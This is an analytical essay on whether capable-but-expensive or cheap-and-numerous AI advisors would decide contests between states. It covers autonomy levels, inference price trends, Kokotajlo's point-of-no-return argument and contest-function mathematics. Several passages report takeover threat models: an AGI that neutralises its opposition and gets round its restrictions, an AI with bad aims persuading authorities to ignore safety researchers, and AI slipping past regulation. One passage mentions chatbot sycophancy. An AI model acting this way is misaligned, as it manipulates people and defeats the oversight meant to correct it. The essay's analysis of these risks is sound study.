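# Whether the best or the cheapest AI advisors decide strategic competition

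## What an AI advisor is, and what capability and cost mean

States, companies and political parties use AI systems for advice on strategy, negotiation and persuasion. Writers on the subject disagree about which kind of AI gives an edge over a rival. Some expect the most capable system to matter most, even if it is enormously expensive. Others, drawing on economics and the study of great powers, expect cheap, widely used AI to matter more.

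Suppose two rival governments each have a million dollars a day to spend on AI advice. The first spends it all on the best strategic advisor in existence. The second runs four thousand ordinary systems at $250 a day each and puts one in every ministry, embassy and brigade staff. On the capability view, the first government should expect to come out ahead, because a few choices decide a contest and the better advisor gets more of them right. On the cost view, the second should, because a state's strength comes from thousands of decent decisions and only cheap AI can advise on all of them.

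The example is simpler than real life because both governments have the same money, both may use whatever they can pay for, and officials in both listen to the advice they get. It also uses the terms "advisor", "best" and "cheap", which can each mean several things.

### Advisors, agents and labour

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends or carries out strategic choices for a person or organisation that keeps formal authority. The choices may concern plans, bargaining, persuasion or forecasts. In national security, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), an advisor might summarise documents, predict an adversary's moves and recommend actions. The same paper raises doubts about going further, because reading an opponent's intentions or signalling national resolve takes human insight, and a system's speed may be a weakness in a crisis that leaders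 need to slow down. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six commercial language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) as political advisory tools, using real Romanian bills. Philosophers use the term more loosely. In *AI as IA* (2025), "AI advisors" are systems that improve human decision-making in general, though existing ones mostly help with quite narrow decisions.

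The words "or carries out" bring the advisor close to what the industry calls an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by making plans and using tools such as a web browser. The difference lies in who decides. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they rank agents by the role left to that user. An operator does the planning and calls for help when needed. A collaborator shares the work, and a consultant comments on plans that the agent makes and executes. An approver steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot clear, and an observer watches. (The labels can confuse. On an older scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the "consultant" is the AI, which takes a substantive role only when a human invokes it.)

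An advisor can be on any rung of this ladder except the top one. A system that negotiates with a foreign supplier on a minister's behalf is still an advisor if the minister can refuse the deal. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so an advisor's rung indicates little about how capable it is. For example, a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step.

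A leader who signs whatever an AI system proposes keeps formal authority but gives up most of the judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, and cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage it. But AI advice can also fail to change a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking with a chatbot, after talking with another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. In the chat logs, the chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donations were the same in all three conditions.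 Since human advice had no effect either, the result may have more to do with how people decide about charity than with AI. Still, an advisor works only through whoever makes the decision, and high ratings don't show that its advice influenced that person.

An AI advisor also differs from AI used as mass labour, even if the software is identical. A system that processes customs forms is valuable for the number it processes, while the same system suggesting to an embassy which concession to offer first is valuable if it changes a strategic choice. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that automating many jobs may require AI that is cheaper than people, whereas a single very smart AI costing a million dollars a day might be enough to support a political faction. The first government's advisor is based on that remark.

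### What "more capable" means

Capability is how good a system's best output is on a given strategic task, whatever it costs. The definition specifies a task because today's systems are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" because they excel on some difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. For example, a system may draft a fine negotiating brief and then misjudge the other negotiator.

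*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by the pseudonymous writer benwr on the online forum LessWrong, proposes the term "strategically superhuman agents" for AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such action draws on accurate prediction, especially of people and groups; social skill, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition-building; and the ability to plan and gather resources over years while adjusting to events. Among humans, these are the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The definition leaves out much of what people include in "artificial general intelligence", such as the dexterity to turn a Rubik's Cube, because an agent that lacks such an ability can pay or persuade someone who has it.

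The bar is high because it refers to groups. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* suggests, from a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence in head-to-head cognitive competition. A system could therefore out-think the best living diplomat and still not out-think a foreign ministry.

benwr wants the term in order to mark a date. If somebody builds such an agent without giving it goals compatible with human interests, and without understanding and enforcing limits on what it can do, then from that day humans are "more like pawns than players", even if nothing dramatic happens at once.

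Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision-analysis tools, describes a more modest kind of AI advisor in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). Gooen's "AI intellectuals" are software systems that can do high-level strategic analysis, make complex judgments and offer insights comparable to those of human intellectuals such as management consultants, hedge fund managers, think tank researchers and political strategists. Gooen's sample questions for them include what strategic mistakes Microsoft is making, which public companies would benefit most from firing their chief executives, and which systems of government best promote economic development.

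Gooen expects these systems to become useful gradually, with no threshold, much as basic driver assistance was useful long before cars could fully drive themselves. Early systems help with research and fact-checking, later ones help with drafts and analysis, and people gradually learn how far to trust them. In the discussion below the essay, he added that such a system could be worth having even if it were slow and fairly expensive, at perhaps ten dollars per hour of conversation. Around the clock, that is $240 a day, about what the second government pays for each of its cheap advisors. The first government's advisor costs some four thousand times as much.

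In the comments under benwr's post, Gooen objected that a small agent on his laptop, with no limits on it and hardly any money, would not mean that humanity had lost. benwr replied that the definition concerns action in a particular situation, not reasoning alone, so the laptop agent qualifies only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen granted that a system with better strategy than any human and, say, ten billion dollars could do a fair amount of damage, but he doubted that even the most strategically capable human groups are very powerful without large resources.

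Another commenter pointed out that human groups with their own AI advisors become better at strategy, so an AI might never overtake them. benwr accepted this as possible in principle but did not put much hope in it, since AI systems could copy most of the methods that make people stronger.

The exchange about the laptop matters for the two governments because benwr's measure covers the advisor together with its money and its access to the world, while capability as defined above covers the advisor alone. Even the most capable advisor would fail benwr's test if nobody funded it, briefed it or listened to it. If one side wins with a better advisor and a bigger treasury, only the narrower definition makes it possible to ask which of the two caused the win.

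### Training, inference and the cost of a task

Money goes into an AI system at two stages, the first of which is training. In pre-training, a developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

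The second stage is inference, which means running the trained model to get answers. The developer pays for a training run once, whereas inference costs money every time the model answers a question. Both stages use computing power, usually called compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A government that downloads an open-weight model does not pay to train it but still pays for inference.

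Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. Providers commonly set prices per million tokens. The number of tokens in an answer varies widely, especially since developers began building reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These steps use more compute and have improved results, most clearly in mathematics, coding and science. Using more compute in this way to improve answers is called inference-time scaling.

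A million dollars a day could therefore pay for a huge model whose every token is expensive, or for an ordinary model that reasons at great length or makes thousands of attempts at the same problem and keeps the best. Either might produce the superb advice in the example, but a rival with less to spend on training might be unable to build the huge model and still be able to build the ordinary one.

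Cost means the price of getting one task done at a stated level of quality. The price per token is a poor guide to it because models differ in how many tokens they need. In an invented example, one model charges $2 per million tokens and needs 30 million, including false starts, to produce an acceptable negotiating plan, so the plan costs $60. Another charges $20 per million but needs only 2 million, so its plan costs $40. If the first model could not produce an acceptable plan however long it ran, its cost at that level of quality would be undefined. In practice, the price per token and the number of tokens can rise together. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Inequality* that more capable models typically charge more per token and that more complex tasks take more tokens.

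### Cheap, widely available and numerous

In the same paper, Sharp and colleagues use "agentic inequality" to mean the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people and organisations have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number. They write mainly about individuals and organisations but say that similar dynamics extend to competition between states. Their framework, which supplies the rest of the vocabulary, has three dimensions: availability, quality and quantity.

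Quality includes speed, reliability, tool use and disposition (an agent's behavioural tendencies) as well as intelligence. An aggressive disposition can help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* found that models differed in disposition. In its simulated crises, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These qualities need not improve together. Intelligence may become cheap while a few companies still control the databases and software connections that an agent needs to act as well as advise.

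Sharp and colleagues include in availability both whether an actor can get an agent at all (someone sells it, the law allows it, and the infrastructure exists) and whether the actor can afford it and has the skill to use it. When comparing capability with cost, it helps to leave price out, so that availability means who is able and permitted to use a system. Even a very cheap system can then have low availability, for example if its developer charges a few cents a question but serves only approved customers in one country. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments could go further and produce export versions of agents, with weaker planning or less autonomy than the best versions at home. A foreign ministry abroad might then be unable to buy the better advisor even if it could afford it.

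Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one requires expensive hardware and engineers who know how to do it, which gives better-resourced users an advantage.

The number of copies a state runs is separate from both. A rich state can pay to run thousands of copies of an expensive model. A poorer one may have permission to use a cheap model and still run only a few copies, because chips are scarce or because few of its offices have fitted the system into their work. Sharp and colleagues compare using many agents in parallel to directing a distributed workforce, rather than having a better tool. They add that several competent but limited agents may outperform a single more advanced one, particularly when they use different models, instructions or tools. When the agents are very alike, their outputs increasingly overlap, and the benefit of adding more may fall sharply.

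The benefit of having four thousand systems therefore depends heavily on how the second government uses them. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions, and officials ask them all the same question, many of the answers will probably repeat each other. If officials instead give each copy a different problem and its own files, the copies are much less likely to duplicate each other's work, though none gives better advice than it would alone.

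## Why economic forecasts turn on cost and a contest for power may not

Giving each cheap system its own problem is close to how an economy uses AI. Growth comes from huge numbers of separate tasks, so forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend on what AI costs per task. Kokotajlo used the example of the million-dollar advisor to argue that a struggle for power could end before AI becomes cheap enough to change growth much.

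### When AI undercuts a wage

A firm has reason to automate a task when AI can produce the same output for less than it costs to pay people. Suppose a clerk costs $50 an hour and checks ten customs forms an hour, or $5 a form. If an AI system checks forms equally well for $6 each, the firm keeps the clerk. At $4 it switches, and so does every other firm with similar forms. The system may have been able to do the work for years before its price fell that far, without adding anything to growth.

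Some common ways of forecasting when powerful AI will arrive include this threshold. Kokotajlo objects to three of them. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. If growth started at 3% a year, it would rise to 30%. The word "profitable" makes the definition depend on wages. A system that matched people at everything but cost 200 times as much would hardly count, because hardly anyone could use it at a profit.

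Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth to describe the speed of "takeoff", the passage from weak AI to AI that transforms the world. Roughly, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before the first one-year doubling begins. His definition does not mention wages, but output probably could not grow that fast unless AI did much of the world's work at an affordable price.

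David Roodman's model is further from the threshold because it extrapolates the long history of world output and doesn't include tasks or prices. In its median projection, output reaches infinity in 2047, and Kokotajlo uses this to calculate a date of 2037 for transformative AI. Kokotajlo adds that Roodman would probably agree that nobody should forecast AI this way.

Korinek and Suh (2024) model the threshold directly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They split human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low, and walking on two legs over rough ground ranks high. At any given date, only people can do tasks above a certain level of complexity. Below it, firms can use either labour or capital (machines, including AI) and choose by comparing the wage with the price of capital.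 A task therefore has to become feasible for machines, and then cheap enough, before firms automate it.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the level of task complexity that AI can handle rises exponentially, and the results depend on how many tasks are highly complex. In the first scenario, there are always plenty of harder tasks left, and output and wages keep growing at about the pace of the past century. If tasks become rare too quickly as complexity rises, wages eventually collapse, even though some harder tasks always remain. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, AI eventually does all of them, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their simulations of AGI within 20 years or within five, growth is about ten times faster than in the first scenario, and wages collapse. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but some very hard tasks remain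 for a long time, and wages fall and later recover.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built a more detailed model in *GATE* (2025). Its main input is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting value until effective compute passes a threshold. Each tenfold increase after that adds an equal share of tasks until AI can do them all. If reaching that point takes four tenfold increases beyond the threshold, each one adds a quarter of the tasks that only people could do at the start.

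In *GATE* a task also has a running cost, which rises steeply with difficulty. If a task calls for a bigger training run than any so far, a model from a smaller run may still be able to do it with extra inference, up to a set limit. In the simplest version of the formula, a task that calls for a training run 200 times the largest so far takes 200 times the inference it would otherwise need. This penalty shrinks as training runs grow, and eventually disappears. An imagined planner, seeking to maximise people's consumption over time, uses AI for a task only where the benefits exceed the costs.

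A growth model can include an AI system that does something hard at a very high price. In *GATE*, such a system is hardly used until its price falls. But neither model includes a rival. The planner in *GATE* acts for everybody and the firms in Korinek and Suh's model maximise profit, so neither the planner nor the firms can value beating someone else.

### The argument for one expensive system

Kokotajlo is concerned with what he calls the point of no return, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects influence to drain away over a period rather than vanish in a day. His claim is that this may well happen before world growth speeds up noticeably, by which he means to something like 9% a year or more, as he explained in the comments on the AI Alignment Forum's copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*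 (2020). The part of his argument that concerns cost has four premises:

1. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Prices come down later, as compute gets cheaper and algorithms more efficient.
2. Speeding up the whole economy may require AI to do many jobs that people do now, so it has to cost less than they do.
3. A single very smart system might be enough to act as the power behind the throne of a political faction.
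4. Politics and war can move faster than an economy. Growth needs new products, tests, factories and chip plants, often in markets where established firms paid their fixed costs long ago.

If all four hold, there will be a period when AI can change who has power but can't yet do much for growth. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to have proved that this period will occur. He accepts that the point of no return could come as growth accelerates, or years later, and sees this uncertainty as a reason not to use output as a gauge. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates.

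He also thinks an AI system with bad aims would need to do fairly little to win. Its opponents would at first be a small group of researchers, and it could win by persuading the authorities to keep ignoring them, without commanding armies. People could get the same result with weaker AI, for example if a company that dismissed the risks used its latest system to win the argument.

A faction might pay a price for an AI advisor that no employer would. Suppose control of a government is worth $10 billion to a faction, and an advisor raises its chance of getting control by five percentage points. The advisor is then worth up to $500 million. At $1 million a day, it costs $365 million a year, so the faction should hire it. A firm that processes forms would never pay that much, because each form is worth a few dollars no matter who processes it.

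Wages still matter to the faction, because for $365 million a year it could instead hire 3,650 people at $100,000 each. The AI is worth its price only if it raises the chance of winning by more than those people could, and groups often outperform individuals in this kind of competition. Kokotajlo's premise therefore holds only if the system can do something that a large, well-paid staff cannot do at all, or cannot do in time.

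### Conquest before the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo offers a historical precedent for power changing hands before growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans, held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and coerced many kingdoms they did not rule. Yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and growth did not rise much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change which culture would dominate the world. He also cites the speed of conquest, noting that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

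He warns against relying on the comparison. Other historical cases might fit as well or better, and he is unsure what in European history would correspond to a failure to align AI. He also says the true counterpart of the ships might be the internet and the companies that dominate it, in which case the conquest is already under way.

A commenter under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the economic part of this argument. By the commenter's figures, the UK's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even the first rate was fast compared with earlier millennia, though all three look small now. Spain's growth rose less sharply. The commenter concluded that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700, and that the leading countries are a better guide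 than a world average.

Kokotajlo replied with estimates of world output, which suggest that an observer would first have noticed a change around 1700. By then, he said, the point of no return had already passed. But he conceded that the case was weaker evidence for a gap between power and growth than he had thought. The two were partly arguing about different quantities, since one used population and the other used output. Estimates for these centuries are also rough.

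Even on Kokotajlo's reading, the precedent suggests only that conquest need not wait for industrial growth. It doesn't support the idea that one system can be enough, because ships, forts and harbours are nothing like a single brilliant advisor.

### How long a $10,000 hour stays expensive

Kokotajlo uses a scenario to show that powerful AI could arrive suddenly while economic growth stays slow. A government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions all the major computing centres in the country, and works with the company to build a human-level AGI. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought. The AGI quickly neutralises its opposition. The economy changes much more slowly, partly because the AGI is so expensive, needs more compute, and has to get round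 the restrictions placed on it.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for $100,000 costs $50 an hour. The same hours from the AI cost $20 million, or 200 times as much. If the AI's price falls by a constant factor each year, the number of years until the two cost the same is the logarithm of 200 divided by the logarithm of that factor. If the price falls tenfold each year, for example, they cost the same after about 2.3 years.

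Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token of matching leading models' scores fell on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. A drop as large as the one in Kokotajlo's example has already happened on at least one measure. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for $0.18, a 208-fold fall in under two years.

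In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on the test by the lowest price per token available at the time, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for the difference from earlier estimates. Newer models, especially reasoning models, produce far more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold while the number of tokens rises fivefold, the cost of running the test only halves. Gundlach and colleagues also used prices from April 2024 onwards, whereas Epoch's data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and so cover more of the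 technology's early days. Gundlach and colleagues also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

| What the price measures | Yearly fall | Years for $10,000 to reach $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, fastest case (Epoch AI) | 900-fold | 0.8 |
| Tokens, GPT-4's score on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 1.4 |
| Whole test, highest scores on science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31-fold | 1.5 |
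| Whole test, upper end of main estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10-fold | 2.3 |
| Whole test, lower end of main estimate (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5-fold | 3.3 |
| Whole test, lowest scores on science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 10.0 |

A 50-fold yearly fall in price, also within Epoch's range, again gives about 1.4 years. The price of a whole test matches Kokotajlo's example better, because he prices an hour of thought rather than a token. That measure suggests a gap of two or three years, or about a year and a half if the system's price falls like those of today's highest scorers, which have fallen fastest. A more expensive system would not take much longer. An advisor that runs around the clock for a million dollars a day costs about $42,000 an hour, some 830 times the $50 wage. That gap closes in 4.2 years if prices fall fivefold a year and 1.7 years if they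 fall 50-fold.

These numbers are rough, because they assume that strategic advice gets cheaper at the same rate as answering exam questions, which nobody has measured. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points, and their margin of error is wide enough to include no progress at all. Wages also vary. Someone paid $1 million for the same 2,000 hours costs $500 an hour. If the AI's cost fell fivefold each year, it would undercut that person in 1.9 years, well before it undercut the $100,000 worker. AI could therefore start to affect growth before the gap fully closed.

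These falls are in the cost of matching an old result, and the best results have not become cheaper to get. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks, unadjusted for score, stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split in prices per token. The price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models showed almost no steady trend, which Du attributes to reasoning models, whose prices averaged 31.5 times those of other models. A faction that spends a million dollars a day to have the best advisor may therefore never see its bill fall. It would get a better advisor for the money each year, while its original advisor would become cheap enough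 for everybody.

### Which premises carry the weight

The record so far supports the idea that new abilities start out expensive, but only compared with older AI. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, or several hundred thousand words, which would take a person weeks or months to write. From the day it came out, it cost less than a human for any writing task it could do well enough. It was mainly limited by its abilities rather than its price. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so even the benchmark runs that cost thousands of dollars come to a few dollars per problem, which is less than most programmers would charge to fix a bug.

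A system that costs 200 times the human wage would thus be new, though it could still happen. Gundlach and colleagues mention a breakthrough result by OpenAI on the ARC-AGI benchmark that reportedly cost $3,000 to run, and the inference penalty in *GATE* could open a much larger gap. But if the next abilities arrive as cheaply as most of the recent ones did, they will reach the market without first going through an expensive phase.

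Mass automation seems the safest of the premises, though research may be an exception. Korinek and Suh treat tasks as complements, so the ones AI cannot do hold back everything else, and growth has to come from automating a great many. But the economy, like politics, may have a few tasks for which one superb system is worth almost any price. An expensive system that invented a better battery, for example, would pay for itself many times over, since every factory could use the design. When Korinek and Suh add innovation to their model, automating it raises the returns to both labour and capital, and enough automation can make growth explode.

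Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can bring about a point of no return, so some growth should come first. He replies that faster growth requires AI to do an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that it doesn't seem crazy to him that by then AI would also have the skills for at least one route past the point of no return. Whether he is right depends on how hard those skills are compared with other tasks. If persuading a cabinet is about as hard as the average office job, his reply is sound. If it belongs to the long tail in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, AI could do well over 30% of tasks, and growth could speed up, while people still gave the best political advice. I don't think the essay settles how hard those skills are, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

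Kokotajlo admits that wars are often slower than the conquest of Mexico. Christiano was unconvinced for a different reason. According to Kokotajlo, he expects AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier ones, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. On the other side, Matthew Barnett, another commenter, cited economists' findings that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, and that growth can even slow while firms adapt. Kokotajlo later added a possibility raised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that regulation could keep AI out of most of the economy until it was powerful enough to get past the rules.

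If Barnett and Yudkowsky are right, the price calculation understates the delay. The cost of the AI in the example might match a $50 wage after two years, but the AI might still take several more years to affect growth. Delay helps Kokotajlo's case only if political organisations adapt faster than firms, and ministries also have rules and habits that could slow them down.

Some choices can't be taken back, so even a short gap in access to an advisor matters if the side that has it can use it to do something that lasts. A gap of 1.4 years is long enough to win an election or sign a treaty, and one of 3.3 years is longer than Cortés took to conquer the Aztec Empire. One might object that a short gap changes little, because if the expensive phase lasts three months, a government that could not afford the advisor in March can afford it in June, and few governments are in that position anyway.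 But by June its opponent may have replaced that advisor, since the money that bought one good system in March may now buy a much better one.

Economic output also pays for power, including the power to get an advisor. Running Kokotajlo's system for 2,000 hours costs $20 million, which almost any state could afford. But building it took every major computing centre in a large country, and only a rich country has those. His argument is about the growth of output, and it doesn't make the existing size of an economy any less important. A state that controlled more than half of world output could probably win by brute force, even with mediocre advice.

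Growth can also undo an early win. Suppose one state uses a superb advisor to gain the upper hand but keeps growing at 3% a year, while its rival puts cheap AI to work everywhere and grows at 30%. The rival's economy doubles relative to the winner's in about three years. If the winner had gained a favourable trade agreement, the stronger rival can reopen it. But the rival's growth matters much less if the winner used those three years to take control of its government or chip supply, or if people lost the ability to correct a dangerous AI.

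## When a small edge wins and when numbers win

A government that uses those three years well may still end up only slightly stronger than its rival, say by 20%. A 20% edge barely improves its chances in some contests and nearly guarantees victory in others. Economists model this with a contest function, a formula that converts the two sides' strengths into their chances of winning.

### From strength to the chance of winning

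The best-known formula is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to model lobbying for government favours. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first side's chance of winning is

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

The exponent r measures the contest's decisiveness. The stronger side's odds of winning are the ratio of its strength to the other side's, raised to the power r. A 20% edge therefore means odds of 1.2 to 1 if r is 1, about 2.5 to 1 if r is 5, and about 38 to 1 if r is 20. If the sides are equal, each has a 50% chance whatever r is.

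| Decisiveness (r) | Chance with a 5% edge | Chance with a 20% edge | Chance with twice the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 71% | 97% |
| 20 | 73% | 97% | over 99.99% |

Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result can be a probability of winning the whole prize or a share of it. An election involves both. Suppose two parties divide the votes in proportion to their persuasive strength, so that r is 1. A party with a 20% edge gets only 55% of the votes, but it wins the whole office because it has more votes than the other party.

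In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note two differences between contest functions and the production functions that economists use for factories and farms. A contest function produces a probability of winning instead of a definite output, and a rival's effort counts against one's own. A customs office that becomes 20% more productive clears 20% more forms, no matter what customs offices abroad are doing. But if a government and its rival both become 20% stronger, the government's chance of winning doesn't change.

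Some markets also pay far more than 20% extra for work that is 20% better, even though the customers aren't fighting each other. In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen attributed this to two conditions. First, customers can't make up for low quality with quantity. A patient who needs a difficult operation, for example, would not swap one excellent surgeon for three mediocre ones. Second, the best seller can serve a large market at little extra cost, as a singer can with a single recording. The best singer may then earn many times as much as the next best, although few listeners could say how much better she is.

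Strategic advice often meets the first of Rosen's conditions. The million-dollar advisor does not meet the second, because each new customer needs another million dollars' worth of inference every day. A developer whose model is slightly better than the others and cheap to run is much closer to Rosen's singer, because it pays for training once and can sell to everybody.

### What makes a contest decisive

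Luck is the main thing that lowers r. In one derivation that Jia and colleagues review, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. If the random numbers follow an exponential distribution, each side's chance of winning follows the ratio form exactly, with r equal to 1. Other distributions give other values of r. The contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference as r falls towards zero, while at the other extreme, as r rises without limit, the stronger side always wins, however small its edge.

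Repetition makes a contest more decisive because luck tends to average out. Suppose a 20% edge gives a side a 55% chance of winning each round, and whoever wins most of 101 independent rounds wins overall. The stronger side then wins overall about 82% of the time, roughly the same as in a single round with a decisiveness of 8. A slightly better advisor could therefore be a more reliable advantage in a trade war made up of a hundred separate disputes than in a single summit.

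Early wins can also provide the resources for later ones. In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), Hirshleifer concludes that this makes one side likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. For example, two states might divide all available resources in each round according to the formula and spend everything they get on the next round. If one starts with a 20% edge and r is 1, its edge stays at 20%. If r is 2, its edge grows to 44% after one round, and after four rounds it is more than 18 times as strong as its rival. If r is 0.5, the edge shrinks towards zero.

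These examples assume that the better advisor makes the whole state 20% stronger, but advice is only one part of strength. A state with 20% better advice and half the resources might have only 60% of its rival's strength, and at a decisiveness of 5 its chance of winning would be about 7%. Jia and colleagues also describe a version of the formula that gives one side a fixed advantage outside the exponent, as in a lawsuit where the side telling the truth gets more out of the same spending on evidence. If good advice works the same way, a 20% advantage gives a state a 55% chance of winning against an otherwise equal rival, however decisive the contest is.

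Some contests end in a draw. Jia and colleagues describe a version in which a side wins only if it outperforms the other by some margin. With a decisiveness of 5 and a moderate threshold for victory that doubles the weight on the opponent's strength, a side with a 20% edge wins 55% of the time, loses 17% of the time and draws the rest.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form was wrong for many conflicts. Under it, a side that spends nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent spends anything at all, so peace can never last and nobody ever surrenders. He proposed a difference form instead, in which the chance of winning is

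1 / (1 + exp[k(y − x)])

Here k plays a role similar to decisiveness, and the outcome depends on the absolute difference between the sides' strengths. If k is 0.04, strengths of 12 and 10 give the stronger side a 52% chance of winning, 120 and 100 give it 69%, and 1,200 and 1,000 give it over 99.9%. A fixed percentage edge in advice would therefore matter more between great powers than between small towns. In the ratio form with r equal to 1, the stronger side's chance is 55% in all three cases.

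The two forms also differ on who gains most from a little extra strength. In the difference form, an extra unit of strength is worth most when the sides are exactly equal. Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, likewise writes that in military practice, each extra soldier should add more than the last until an army outnumbers its enemy, and less after that. In the ratio form, an extra unit is worth most when a side is still slightly weaker than its rival. If r is 5, this happens when the side has about 92% of its rival's strength and a 40% chance of winning. If r is 1 or less, each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

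Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply on a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted, which sounds more like diplomacy. The difference form also allows one side to give up. In his numerical example, the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66. The second spends nothing but expects to keep nearly 7% of the prize. A state with little at stake might do best not to buy an advisor.

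It is hard to determine which formula is right or what r is. Jia and colleagues explain that effort is hard to observe, so studies of wars have used casualties or troop numbers instead, with no good way to include morale, intelligence and logistics. The likely result of a contest can also change how hard people try. In a study of basketball, Jia dropped every game where one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. Even with suitable data, the main formulas fit about equally well. The values of 1, 5 and 20 are therefore only examples, and no one has estimated the decisiveness of contests between governments with AI advisors.

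### Adding the number of copies

The table above compares strengths without asking what they are made of. For the two governments, strength depends on how good each advisor is and how many copies are running. A simple way to combine them is

strength = q × nᵃ

where q is quality, n is the number of copies, and the exponent a measures how much extra copies help. This is an illustration, not a measured law. Nobody has estimated a for strategic advice.

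Suppose one advisor is twice as good as another and costs 20 times as much. If two governments have equal budgets, one can run 20 copies of the cheaper advisor for every copy of the better one the other runs. The government with the better advisor has a strength of 2, and its rival has a strength of 20ᵃ. The better advisor has the advantage only if a is below ln 2 / ln 20, or about 0.23.

| Value of copies (a) | Strength of 20 cheap copies | Chance for the better advisor if r = 1 | Chance for the better advisor if r = 5 |
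|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.23 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 31% | 2% |
| 1 | 20 | 9% | about 0.001% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.5% | practically zero |

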